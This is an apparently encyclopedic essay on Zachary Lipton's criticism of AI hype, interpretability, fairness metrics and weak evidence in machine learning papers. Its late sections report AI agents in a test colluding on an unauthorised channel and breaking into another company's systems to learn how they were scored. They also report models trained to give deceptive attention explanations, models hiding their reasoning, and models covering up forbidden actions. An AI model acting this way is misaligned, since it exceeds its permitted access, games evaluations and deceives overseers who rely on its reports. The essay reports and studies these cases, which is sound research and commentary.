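# Zachary Lipton on AI hype, existential risk and machine learning research

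## Lipton's career and his argument about AI hype, the Singularity and existential risk

Zachary Lipton is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers train a program, called a model, on data instead of writing its behaviour by hand. Lipton builds models for medicine and language, and for about a decade he has also criticised the way journalists, futurists and his own colleagues talk about them. He set out his criticism of the public discussion of AI in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, an essay he posted on his blog, Approximately Correct, in March 2017, when he was still a doctoral student. Two of his papers make related criticisms of his own field. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* criticises its loose concepts, and *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* criticises its weak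 evidence.

Lipton studied mathematics and economics at Columbia University and earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of California San Diego, according to Carnegie Mellon University's staff profile, *Zachary Lipton*. He had also been a professional jazz saxophonist. He explained in Super Data Science Podcast's *Generative AI for Medicine, with Prof. Zack Lipton* (2024) that he was drawn to research by his experience as a patient whom doctors did not know how to help, which convinced him that medicine made poor use of its information. He co-wrote *Dive into Deep Learning*, a free online textbook used at more than 500 universities.

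His other post has been at Abridge, a company that the cardiologist Shiv Rao founded in 2018 and whose software drafts medical notes from recorded consultations. Accounts of his title differ because it kept changing. Rao approached him around the time of the founding, and he was an adviser until Abridge (2023) announced him as chief scientific officer. Some months later he also became chief technology officer, and Abridge's *Barrchives Podcast* (2025) lists him as "CTO and Co-Founder". In May 2026 Abridge (2026) named San Oo chief technology officer. A company spokesperson said in Healthcare Dive's report of the change that Lipton had moved to a science advisory role after receiving tenure at Carnegie Mellon.

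### The argument of 2017

Lipton began his essay by granting that much of the excitement about AI was deserved, because computer vision and speech recognition had improved enough to matter in medical imaging, law and recycling. People were searching for "machine learning" nearly five times as often as they had five years earlier. But he complained that interest had grown far faster than understanding, and that many people knew something important was happening without having any concrete idea what it was.

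Lipton thought that hardly anyone was in a position to explain machine learning to the public. Few academics had the inclination or the talent to write for a general audience, and few journalists could follow the technical work. People he called charlatans and opportunists filled the gap. When he blogged for KDnuggets, a data science site, his articles on deep learning (the training of models built from many layers of simple computing units) drew about ten times as many readers as his other pieces. Writers who depend on clicks therefore have a strong reason to write about deep learning, even though it is the subject their readers are least able to check.

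Lipton cited several symptoms of AI hype. Companies such as IBM circulated lists of "AI influencers", most of whom had no discernible expertise in AI. Maureen Dowd had written about Elon Musk, the AI researcher Demis Hassabis and the prospect of an AI apocalypse in a *Vanity Fair* article that Lipton called a masterclass in low-quality journalism. Educated people who learned what he did for a living kept asking him about the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves itself beyond human understanding or control. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had popularized the idea, which Lipton described as "a quasi-religious event with no reliable definition or connection to science".

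The last step of Lipton's argument moves from bad articles to their political effects. He wrote that cartoonish accounts of string theory do little harm because particle physics is not about to change the job market or free speech, whereas machine learning might change both. He argued that if people cannot understand the technology affecting their lives, politicians will not argue about it clearly, voters will not make informed decisions, and a democratic society will not be able to regulate it or manage its economic effects. He supported this step least. Democracies regulate medicines and aircraft although most voters could not explain how they work, because they leave the details to specialists. Lipton would have needed to show that AI is different, or that the specialists were reading the same bad articles.

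He promised four further posts, on the influencer industry, futurism, the failures of the press and the dangers of misinformation. In the futurism post, he planned to argue against the Singularity and "ancestor simulations", the idea that we live in a computer simulation run by a later civilisation. The essay itself only sketches this argument. Lipton objects that the ideas are vague, unfalsifiable and tinged with mysticism, and that newspapers present them alongside sober reasoning without qualification. He had to defend the argument in the comments sooner than he had planned.

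### What his readers objected

One reader of Approximately Correct replied that the Singularity rests on ordinary data, since technological capability grows as a "double exponential". Lipton asked what exactly was growing, given that technology is not a quantity. The reader then named a quantity: W, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Its growth, he claimed, follows

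W = W₀ · exp(C₁ · exp(C₂ · t)),

where t is time and W₀, C₁ and C₂ are constants. Under ordinary exponential growth the yearly percentage gain stays the same. Under this formula the percentage gain itself grows exponentially.

Measurements could refute that claim, so the charge of meaninglessness fails against this version. Other readers pointed out that the table he had linked to ended in 1998 and that chip makers were nearing the smallest components that physics allows. He defended his prediction with another one, Kurzweil's forecast that three-dimensional molecular computing would take over when conventional chips stalled.

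Even if the curve is right, it describes the price of computing, and a further premise is needed to conclude that a machine will escape human understanding. One commenter denied any such link, arguing that researchers had so little idea what to compute that even an infinitely fast processor would scarcely help them. This now looks too strong, because developers have since obtained much of the improvement in AI by training larger models on more data. Still, a price curve does not show when a machine will be able to redesign itself, or whether it ever will. A defender of futurism objected that everybody wants facts about the future, and that insisting on them means insisting on clairvoyance. The objection has some force, because if a forecast is "quasi-religious" whenever nobody can check it yet, the forecast that no such machine will appear is quasi-religious too.

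Another reader raised a more damaging objection, that Lipton had picked the easiest target in Kurzweil, who extrapolates trends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a machine much better than people at achieving its goals would be dangerous if those goals differed from ours, and that making them match is hard. This is an argument for existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and it does not depend on extrapolating trends or predicting a date. The reader wrote that he loved thoughtful criticism of Yudkowsky's view but could never find any, because critics conflated it with Kurzweil's and laughed at the result.

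The reader was right about this. To answer Yudkowsky, Lipton would have had to argue that nobody can build such a machine, or that its builders could easily give it acceptable goals. Saying there is "no reliable definition" does neither. One could reply that he was describing Kurzweil's Singularity, the one strangers asked him about. But his remarks about the *Vanity Fair* article, with its talk of Armageddon, went beyond Kurzweil's version, and in them he did not distinguish an argument about goals from a prophecy.

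Another critic thought Lipton was exaggerating the problem. This reader said that journalists consistently distinguished narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, which would match people at all kinds of task. In the reader's view, narrow AI did threaten jobs, general AI was an existential threat, and neither Lipton nor anyone else had "the slightest clue" how far off general AI was. A third participant answered that a doctoral student in machine learning probably did have a rough idea, and that working scientists usually gave much longer estimates than the media. Lipton flatly disagreed with the critic about the scale of the problem. He said that bad coverage now far outweighed good, and named a few reporters he respected, among them Jack Clark, who had left Bloomberg for the AI company OpenAI. He compared the situation with the failure to cover the derivatives market before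 the financial crisis, and said that anyone who understood machine learning well enough to report on it could earn an enormous salary doing something else.

Lipton did not base his estimate of the proportions on a count, as one commenter complained. He relied on his own traffic figures, some conspicuous bad examples and long acquaintance with the subject. Another commenter, from a different profession, suggested that AI was getting the same treatment as law, medicine and economics, and that experts in AI had only just begun to notice. If so, there was no epidemic peculiar to AI, though the consequences could still be worse than in other fields. Later journalism does little to settle the matter. dot.LA attributed a "daily crush" of excited AI stories to readers' fascination, the same explanation Lipton gave, but it relied on a 2018 *Guardian* article in which Lipton himself had called such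 reporting "sensationalized crap", so it is not independent support for his view.

A reader noted that scientists also exaggerate, and cited the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had described the computations inside a network as "thoughts". Lipton conceded that academics shared the blame. He had watched researchers who were careful in their papers go on to found companies with names like "BrainMind".

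### The harms he thought neglected

When a reader asked what damage the misinformation did, Lipton answered that people worry about the wrong problems, such as sentient AI, and overlook concrete ones. He listed discrimination by algorithms that make decisions about people, unemployment caused by technology, and the surrender of control to recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next. He wrote that these systems optimise only for clicks, and gave Facebook's trouble with fake news as an example.

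An older researcher told the younger generation to stop whining, saying the field had earned its bad press by promising translation machines and human-like conversation in the 1970s and failing to deliver them. Lipton replied that he was complaining on behalf of the public, which hype harmed, and not researchers, who benefited from it through high salaries and open professorships. In the 1970s, he argued, a false picture of machine learning did ordinary people little harm because machine learning was only an idea, but by 2017 it was driving cars and selecting the news.

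The most durable part of his position in this reply is a claim about priorities. Lipton argued that talk of an AI catastrophe was crowding out concern about harms already under way. He did not argue, in the essay or the exchange that followed, that AI could never cause a catastrophe. His claim holds only if public concern is limited, so that attention to sentient machines reduces attention to biased algorithms. He assumed this without giving evidence. Worry about distant dangers could just as well bring attention, and regulators, to the nearer ones. His third harm also fits poorly with the contrast he was drawing. A recommender system that optimizes for clicks at the expense of its users has the wrong goal, and Yudkowsky's argument concerns the same fault in a far more capable machine.

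### From language models to Abridge

In February 2019 Lipton found a case that fitted his theory of the press almost perfectly. OpenAI had trained a language model, a model that learns to predict text and can then write it. Such a model assigns a probability to a sequence of words by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

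The program generates text by repeatedly picking a next word according to these probabilities. OpenAI published samples of its model's writing but announced that it would withhold the model because it feared people would use it to impersonate others or fabricate news. *The Guardian* told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse.

Lipton wrote on his blog that the work was good and the results unsurprising. Google and others had been building similar systems, and any of dozens of laboratories could have done the same within a month or two, so it was hard to see what withholding this one model would achieve. He accepted that machine-written text posed a risk, and in 2015 he had himself trained models to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He objected to how the story had spread. The blogs of famous corporate laboratories gave hurried journalists a steady supply of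 material that was just reliable enough to print, which let the laboratories set the public narrative.

Readers also objected to this argument. One pointed out that OpenAI had expected others to reproduce the model, and had described its decision as an experiment meant to buy time for a discussion of what researchers should publish. Lipton answered that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start that discussion. A former machine learning researcher suggested that specialists had lost their sense of how remarkable the systems had become, since people outside the field had no idea that a computer could now write long, coherent passages. In retrospect, Lipton underrated this second point. He was right that the model was one step in the direction the whole field was moving, but he gave much less thought to where that would lead, and outsiders' astonishment turned out to be a fair guide to it.

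Lipton continued to doubt large claims about language models. The Gradient Podcast's *Zachary Lipton* (2022), recorded shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, has a segment on what people miss when they say that BERT, a Google language model, "learns linguistic structure". He did predict an effect on employment, telling *The New York Times*, "This will affect tasks that are more repetitive ..." His Carnegie Mellon University profile includes that remark and his warning to the Canadian broadcaster CBC that success at prediction "can blind people to the fact that not every problem is a prediction problem".

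By March 2024 Lipton was an officer of an AI company that had just raised $150 million, and his tone towards OpenAI had changed. On the Super Data Science Podcast he called it "a great pioneer" for the way it trained ChatGPT. Developers usually train models on examples of correct answers, but OpenAI also collected people's judgements of which answers were better and trained on those. Lipton admired this because a system that learns from judgements can keep improving at a task even when nobody knows what a perfect answer would be. He doubted that anyone else had built such a system that reached so many people and learned so effectively from their feedback.

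Lipton still disliked overclaiming after he moved into business. He said that Abridge could not go around "like Elon", promising full autonomy before the technology was ready, and he compared its product to a very good auto-complete that leaves the doctor in charge. When the host, Jon Krohn, imagined hospitals that might, decades in the future, make recommendations without a doctor, Lipton said that he enjoyed science fiction but did not spend much time thinking about how to remove the doctor. He wanted to keep what a company may responsibly claim today separate from speculation, a distinction he had faulted the press for failing to make in 2017. He acknowledged that Abridge also had a commercial reason to be careful, because hospitals will not buy from a company they think reckless.

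### The 2017 argument after the events of 2026

The writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and the "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in prediction contests, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models) made up of hard mathematics problems. They reached 94% by September.

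These figures weaken the idea that sober experts are a reliable check on public excitement, though they don't show that newspapers in 2017 described machine learning accurately, which was Lipton's actual subject. A reader who said nobody knew how far off general AI was was more accurate than one who trusted specialists to have a rough idea. Lipton's suspicion of corporate publicity also looks weaker, because Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who heavily discounted their forecasts between 2025 and 2026 would have been further from the truth.

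The evidence on loss of control is even harder to fit into his scheme. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents from OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

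A person can find the break-in, in which agents attacked another company's computers to find out how they were being marked, alarming without believing in sentient machines or Kurzweil's curves. In 2017 Lipton had sorted the dangers of AI into concrete harms and science fiction, and the break-in is a concrete harm although it resembles the fiction. In his 2019 post he also mocked the press attention given to an OpenAI result showing that a system trained on the wrong objective learns behaviour its makers dislike, because he thought the finding too obvious to be news. It was obvious, and the break-in looks like a serious instance of it. The incident is still a long way from extinction or a permanent loss of control, and it does not establish that either will follow, but it undermines his confidence that such worries were a distraction.

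His demand for careful distinctions has held up better. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how fast AI has its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks where a computer can verify the answer and what it achieves on open-ended ones. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. That prospect is close to the self-improvement central to the Singularity, and researchers can now discuss it in terms of particular tasks and rates of progress. Lipton's phrase "no connection to science" therefore no longer fits it, though the phrase may still apply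 to Kurzweil's version.

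## Interpretability and fairness as undefined goals

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine learning researchers called their models interpretable, meaning roughly that people could understand them, but seldom explained what understanding a model involved. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". After reading the literature, he concluded that it was ill-defined. A year later, he also complained that the Singularity had no definition.

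He then asked why anybody wants an interpretable model. Developers usually score a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers on examples held back from training. They can do this without knowing how the model works, so a person who also asks for an interpretation must want something the score does not measure. An employer, for example, wants a hiring model to pick productive people ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a number for the model to maximise. Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability when a model's formal objective leaves out part of what they want from it.

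### Five aims under one name

Lipton found five such goals in the literature, the first of which was trust. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, test results provide it and an interpretation adds nothing. But people may also care which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only where people fail too, they lose nothing by handing over the decision. They have a reason to keep supervising it if it fails on cases that people find easy.

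Other researchers wanted causality, and hoped that inspecting a model would suggest causes, as a statistical association between smoking and lung cancer once did. But a third factor can always produce an association, and only further study can rule that out. Transferability is a model's ability to keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example was a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risks. This fit the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

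Lipton used "informativeness" to mean giving a human decision-maker more than a bare answer. A diagnostic model might show a doctor similar past cases, which could help her even if she learned nothing about how the model worked. The last aim was fair decisions. A defendant cannot learn from an accuracy figure whether a model that predicts reoffending discriminates by race. Under proposed European regulations, people would be able to contest such decisions, and Lipton pointed out that an explanation would help them only if it contained claims they could prove false. He found little published work on explanations of this kind.

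A method can serve one of these aims but not the others. For example, similar cases can inform a doctor but might not have exposed the mistake about asthma. Lipton therefore wanted anyone who called a model interpretable to state which sense they meant.

### Whether a simple model is easier to understand

Lipton divided the proposed methods into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and explanations produced after the fact. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) still uses this division to introduce the subject. Lipton gave transparency three meanings. Simulatability means that a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and step makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably settles on a single solution.

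Researchers often said that linear models were interpretable and neural networks were not. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose a hospital uses a linear model to predict which patients will die. If the model has three inputs, a doctor can check the sum on paper. But if engineers improve the model by taking 40 measurements, such as heart rate, and summarising each in ten ways (highest, lowest, average and so on) over five periods of time, it will have 40 × 10 × 5 = 2,000 inputs. Checking one prediction then takes 2,000 multiplications. Checking a neural network with three inputs and two hidden units takes eight, plus a simple function applied twice.

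The individual weights become hard to interpret as well. Say the model gives a weight of +0.4 to the highest heart rate in the last six hours and −0.3 to the average over the same period. If the patient's heart rate is ten beats a minute higher throughout, the score changes by 0.4 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +1, so the predicted risk goes up. Anyone who looked only at the −0.3 would conclude that a faster heart rate lowers the risk. Lipton similarly warned that vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

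The comparison shows that a linear formula guarantees only algorithmic transparency. It does not make neural networks transparent, because those in real use are far too large to follow by hand. Networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, whose meaning is at least clear, while linear models often need elaborate hand-made inputs to perform as well. Lipton returned to this point in his contribution to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023). He argued that researchers had felt they understood the older models, but that much of those models' success came from the hand-made inputs, for which nobody had a satisfying theory.

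Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agreed that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, but she thought people could still make models interpretable by keeping them small. She called it a myth that this necessarily reduces accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. Rudin reported that a model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, was equally accurate. She added that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS surveys will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

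Rudin's three rules are simulatable, so she commits to a specific meaning of interpretability, as Lipton asked. She also weakens his warning that doctors who insist on transparent models may give up predictive power. Her argument is good for tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records. For images, she claimed only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, and no short list of rules does what a language model does.

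### Training a model to give a misleading explanation

When a model is too large to follow, researchers can still produce a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for the model's output but need not describe how the model computed it. They may highlight the parts of an image that most affect the answer, or train a second model to put reasons into words. Lipton accepted that such explanations could be useful, and producing them doesn't make the original model less accurate. But he warned that developers who tuned explanations to satisfy people might end up with plausible but false ones. He compared these to the explanations of admissions officers who cite "leadership" when they are really discriminating by race or sex.

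Lipton later helped to build a model that did this. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, a paper he co-wrote, examined attention, a component of most language models. Attention combines the numerical representations of the words in a text into a weighted average, with weights α₁, …, αₙ that add up to 1. Many researchers took a large weight as a sign that the model was relying on that word. Pruthi and his co-authors chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

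R = −λ · log(1 − Σ αᵢmᵢ),

where mᵢ is 1 for a forbidden word and 0 for any other. The sum is the share of attention that falls on forbidden words. If the share is zero the penalty is zero, and as the share approaches 1 the penalty grows without limit. The constant λ sets its strength.

They tried this on four classification tasks. The first was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, with words such as "she" and "Mr" forbidden. Most of the surgeons were men, and the researchers removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons to encourage the model to use gender. The second was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with pronouns forbidden. The third was to judge whether a film review was favourable, with the whole review forbidden and an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia as the only other text. The fourth was to predict graduate admissions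 from reference letters, with the student's rank and percentile forbidden. The results below are for BERT with λ = 1. BERT has many sets of attention weights, and the attention figures are for the set that gave the forbidden words the most attention.

| Task | Accuracy with forbidden words removed | Accuracy before penalty | Accuracy after penalty | Attention to forbidden words before | Attention after |
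|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 99.7% | under 0.001% |
| Gender | 72.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | under 0.0001% |
| Film review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 96.2% | under 0.001% |
| Admission | 68.2% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 28.9% | under 0.01% |

Attention to the forbidden words fell almost to zero, and accuracy barely changed. The model must still have been using the words, because it did worse when the researchers removed them. Removing them reduced accuracy slightly on the surgeon task and by much more on the gender and film review tasks. Smaller models lost more accuracy under the penalty, with one falling from 76.9% to 61.0% on the film reviews. In translation from English to German, the strong penalty lowered the standard quality score from 24.4 to 20.6.

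Pruthi and colleagues also found out how the models kept using the forbidden words despite the penalty. One type of model passes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the words next to a pronoun already carried its gender. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to zero, this model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A simpler model, which could not pass information between words, used larger numbers to represent the forbidden words, so even a tiny attention weight on them had an effect.

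Finally, they showed three graduate students biographies with words highlighted according to the model's attention. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, although the model relied on gender in both cases. The students rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness and the ordinary ones 3.00. Three people are too few to estimate how often auditors would be fooled, but the students agreed almost perfectly, and they had seen nothing suspicious in the highlights.

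This does not mean that attention misleads when nobody has tampered with it. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same predictions, but they altered the weights separately for each text, without training any model that would produce them. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) defended attention against their paper, arguing that attention offers an explanation and nobody should expect it to be the only one.

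They then tested whether ordinary attention weights carry information. They took the weights from a trained model and imposed them on a simpler one that processed each word in isolation. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, the simpler model scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights, out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It scored 0.503 with weights from a model trained to have misleading attention. On a task about anaemia, however, it did as well with the misleading weights as with the ordinary ones.

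Both papers can be right, because they used different definitions. Ordinary attention often indicates which words matter, which may be enough for a developer looking for faults in her own model. A regulator has to consider that the company may have trained the model to make its attention misleading, so attention is poor evidence for her. Attention can be uninformative even without tampering. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports tests in which researchers told a language model not to use a certain word. The model's attention to the instruction was nearly identical whether or not it used the word.

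### What doctors would accept

Researchers often justified their work on interpretability by claiming that doctors refuse to act on a prediction without a reason. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, objected that few had asked doctors what they wanted. No explanation technique can satisfy a patient or borrower who demands that the decision-maker understand what an illness or a loan is, because a model trained only to predict labels lacks that understanding. Researchers also blamed neural networks for faults that linear models share, such as failing to tell a cause from a coincidence.

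Lipton was equally critical of those who dismissed the demand for interpretability because people cannot explain their decisions either. He replied that people do explain themselves, using what they know about the world. For example, every speaker at his conference could describe how submitting a paper led to a trip to California. A linear model, unlike a person, may be simple enough to simulate, but it cannot show which facts about the world its prediction depends on.

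Lipton did not survey doctors, and his remarks about what researchers neglect rest on his own experience. Later evidence suggests that the demand for interpretability may be weaker than he assumed. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes a citizen jury study in which people were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than elsewhere. It also quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who observed that doctors already use electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression without knowing how it works. But doctors know from trials that the treatment works, and good test scores alone do not make a model comparable to a proven treatment. The pneumonia model was accurate on its data but would have harmed people with asthma.

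### Interpretability with a stated purpose

Interpretability researchers at the large AI companies now state the purpose of their work much more clearly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and would judge methods by measurable tasks connected to safety. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team would concentrate on work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down.

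This answers the part of Lipton's complaint about purpose. He also asked for evidence that a method achieves its purpose, which is harder to supply. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third model to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved information about the activity. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so these are post-hoc explanations of the kind Lipton worried about.

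The researchers at Anthropic know this and check the descriptions by other means. In one audit, the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 believed, without saying so, that it was being tested, and the team corroborated its findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, and those agents did better than agents without it. This test is close to what Lipton had in mind, because it has a fixed objective and the method could have failed it. But it works only because the researchers planted the fault and know the right answer. Nobody has a known answer to check against when a fault arises by accident, and Lindsey reports a growing need to investigate such faults, including models' attempts to cover up actions they were forbidden to take.

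### Fairness and the hidden proxy

Lipton treated fairness the same way, as a quality people want in a model but developers replace with a formula. American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from practices that look neutral but harm one group without justification. Computer scientists had turned each into a numerical condition. Treatment parity excludes protected characteristics, such as sex, from the model's inputs. Impact parity requires the model to select the same proportion of each group. Researchers designed some algorithms to meet both conditions by using sex during training but not when the model made decisions.

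Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tested one of these algorithms on 2,000 invented job applicants. The imaginary employer had hired purely on experience, and the men averaged about 11 years and the women about 5. The women also tended to have longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The algorithm nearly equalised the two hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience whom the employer would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the employer would have rejected. Like the models that hid their attention to pronouns, this algorithm complied with a formal ban on using certain information but got it indirectly, here through hair length.

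The paper's alternative is to use sex openly. The employer estimates each applicant's probability p of being suitable and hires those for whom p ≥ t, with a separate threshold t for men and for women. She makes the fewest mistakes by hiring the applicants with the highest probabilities in each group, however many she hires from it, so no blind rule that hires the same proportion of each group can be more accurate. Ranking women by probability also means that none loses her place to a less suitable woman with longer hair.

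They repeated the comparison on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections to simulate bias. The blind algorithm raised women's predicted admission rate from 71.4% of the men's to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to almost full equality with less than a 1% loss in accuracy. This advantage depends on good estimates of p, which biased records may not provide. The legal status of separate thresholds is also disputed, as they acknowledge.

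Separate thresholds are still a way to satisfy a formula, equal rates of selection, and Lipton soon criticised that goal too. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) borrowed a distinction from political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and recommend closing the gap between that world and ours. Non-ideal theorists start from an actual injustice and ask what caused it, who is responsible and what would happen if those responsible intervened. Fazelpour and Lipton argued that most research on fair algorithms was small-scale ideal theory, because researchers defined fairness as equality between groups and then minimised the difference.

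A judge who refuses parole to everyone treats all groups equally but wrongs many prisoners. Numerical equality also ignores history. In American universities, white students are under-represented relative to Asian students, and black students relative to white students. A formula treats both as the same kind of gap, but discrimination helped produce the second, while the first arose despite discrimination against Asians. A gap also does not show who should act. If unequal schooling leads to unequal hiring, the formula does not determine how much of the remedy the employer owes.

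Fazelpour and Lipton used this argument to reinterpret well-known proofs that a model generally cannot satisfy several fairness formulas at once. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another would repay a loan. A lender who predicted repayment perfectly would approve the two groups at different rates, and she could equalise the rates only by making errors. Fazelpour and Lipton concluded only that a lender cannot remove every disparity by herself, because she controls her own decisions but not the history that made the groups unequal, and that she therefore has to decide which disparities matter most. Some other people took the proofs to mean that fairness was impossible.

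Fazelpour and Lipton worried that companies would use the formulas to avoid that decision. The hiring firm Pymetrics had described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on a single measure. They wanted developers to study how a disparity arose and how a model would affect the people around it over time. They did not offer a procedure for choosing among disparities, and said the choice would need human judgement for the foreseeable future. An employer who accepts their argument still has to set thresholds, but can no longer justify them just by showing that the numbers are equal.

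## Weak evidence in machine learning papers and benchmarks

Lipton's complaint about undefined words was part of a broader criticism of how his colleagues argue. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four faults they thought were becoming more common in machine learning papers. They took their examples mainly from their own work and that of established researchers, because criticism might harm students, who could not respond on equal terms.

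Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford University, has also worked on risks from advanced AI. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out ways that machine learning systems could cause accidents. A researcher can therefore demand better evidence from machine learning papers without dismissing those risks. *Troubling Trends* criticises an equation in *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, for treating "intelligence" and "optimization power" as if a single number could measure each. A person can accept this objection to one equation and still think Bostrom is right about the danger.

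### Four faults

Lipton and Steinhardt's first objection was to speculation presented as explanation. Their main example was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between the layers of a neural network. Its inventors wrote that it helped by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those numbers during training. They never specified how to measure these changes, and later work suggested that the explanation might be wrong. By then another paper had repeated it as "well-known". Lipton and Steinhardt did not object to speculation that authors labelled as such. They praised the paper that introduced dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, for confining its comparison with sexual reproduction to a section called "Motivation".

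They also complained that researchers often change several things at once and never find out which change improved the score. Researchers could usually find out with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. One group found that a series of improvements credited to complicated new network designs actually came from better tuning of the settings that researchers choose before training. With equal tuning, the best results came from the LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time and had hardly changed since 1997.

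The economist Paul Romer coined the word "mathiness" for mathematics that makes an argument look rigorous without making it clearer. Lipton and Steinhardt found it in the paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. The paper contains a theorem about convex problems, in which making small improvements always leads towards the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem had little bearing on the experiments. Other researchers later found an error in its proof, though Adam worked well anyway. Lipton recalled that an experienced colleague had once advised him to put more equations in a paper because reviewers would find it more convincing.

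The last fault was misuse of language. Reading comprehension had once been a grand challenge for AI, but researchers now used the phrase to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. A reader told that a model is good at reading comprehension will naturally assume that it understands what it reads, although nobody has argued that it does. Lipton and Steinhardt also listed "fear", from one of Lipton's own papers, as a suggestive term. They repeated his earlier point that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning.

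### Whether higher standards would slow the field

Lipton and Steinhardt said that they were speculating when they called these faults a growing trend. They did not count papers or compare one year with another, so their examples show that the faults occur in influential work but not that they have become more common.

Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt suspected that success had made the field complacent, since reviewers hesitate to reject a paper with excellent results and a bad explanation. The field had also grown quickly since about 2012, which left fewer experienced reviewers for each paper. Inexperienced reviewers may demand novel designs or be impressed by irrelevant theorems. Journalists liked descriptions that made algorithms sound human, and Lipton had noticed that investors were sometimes attracted to start-ups whose research had been in the news.

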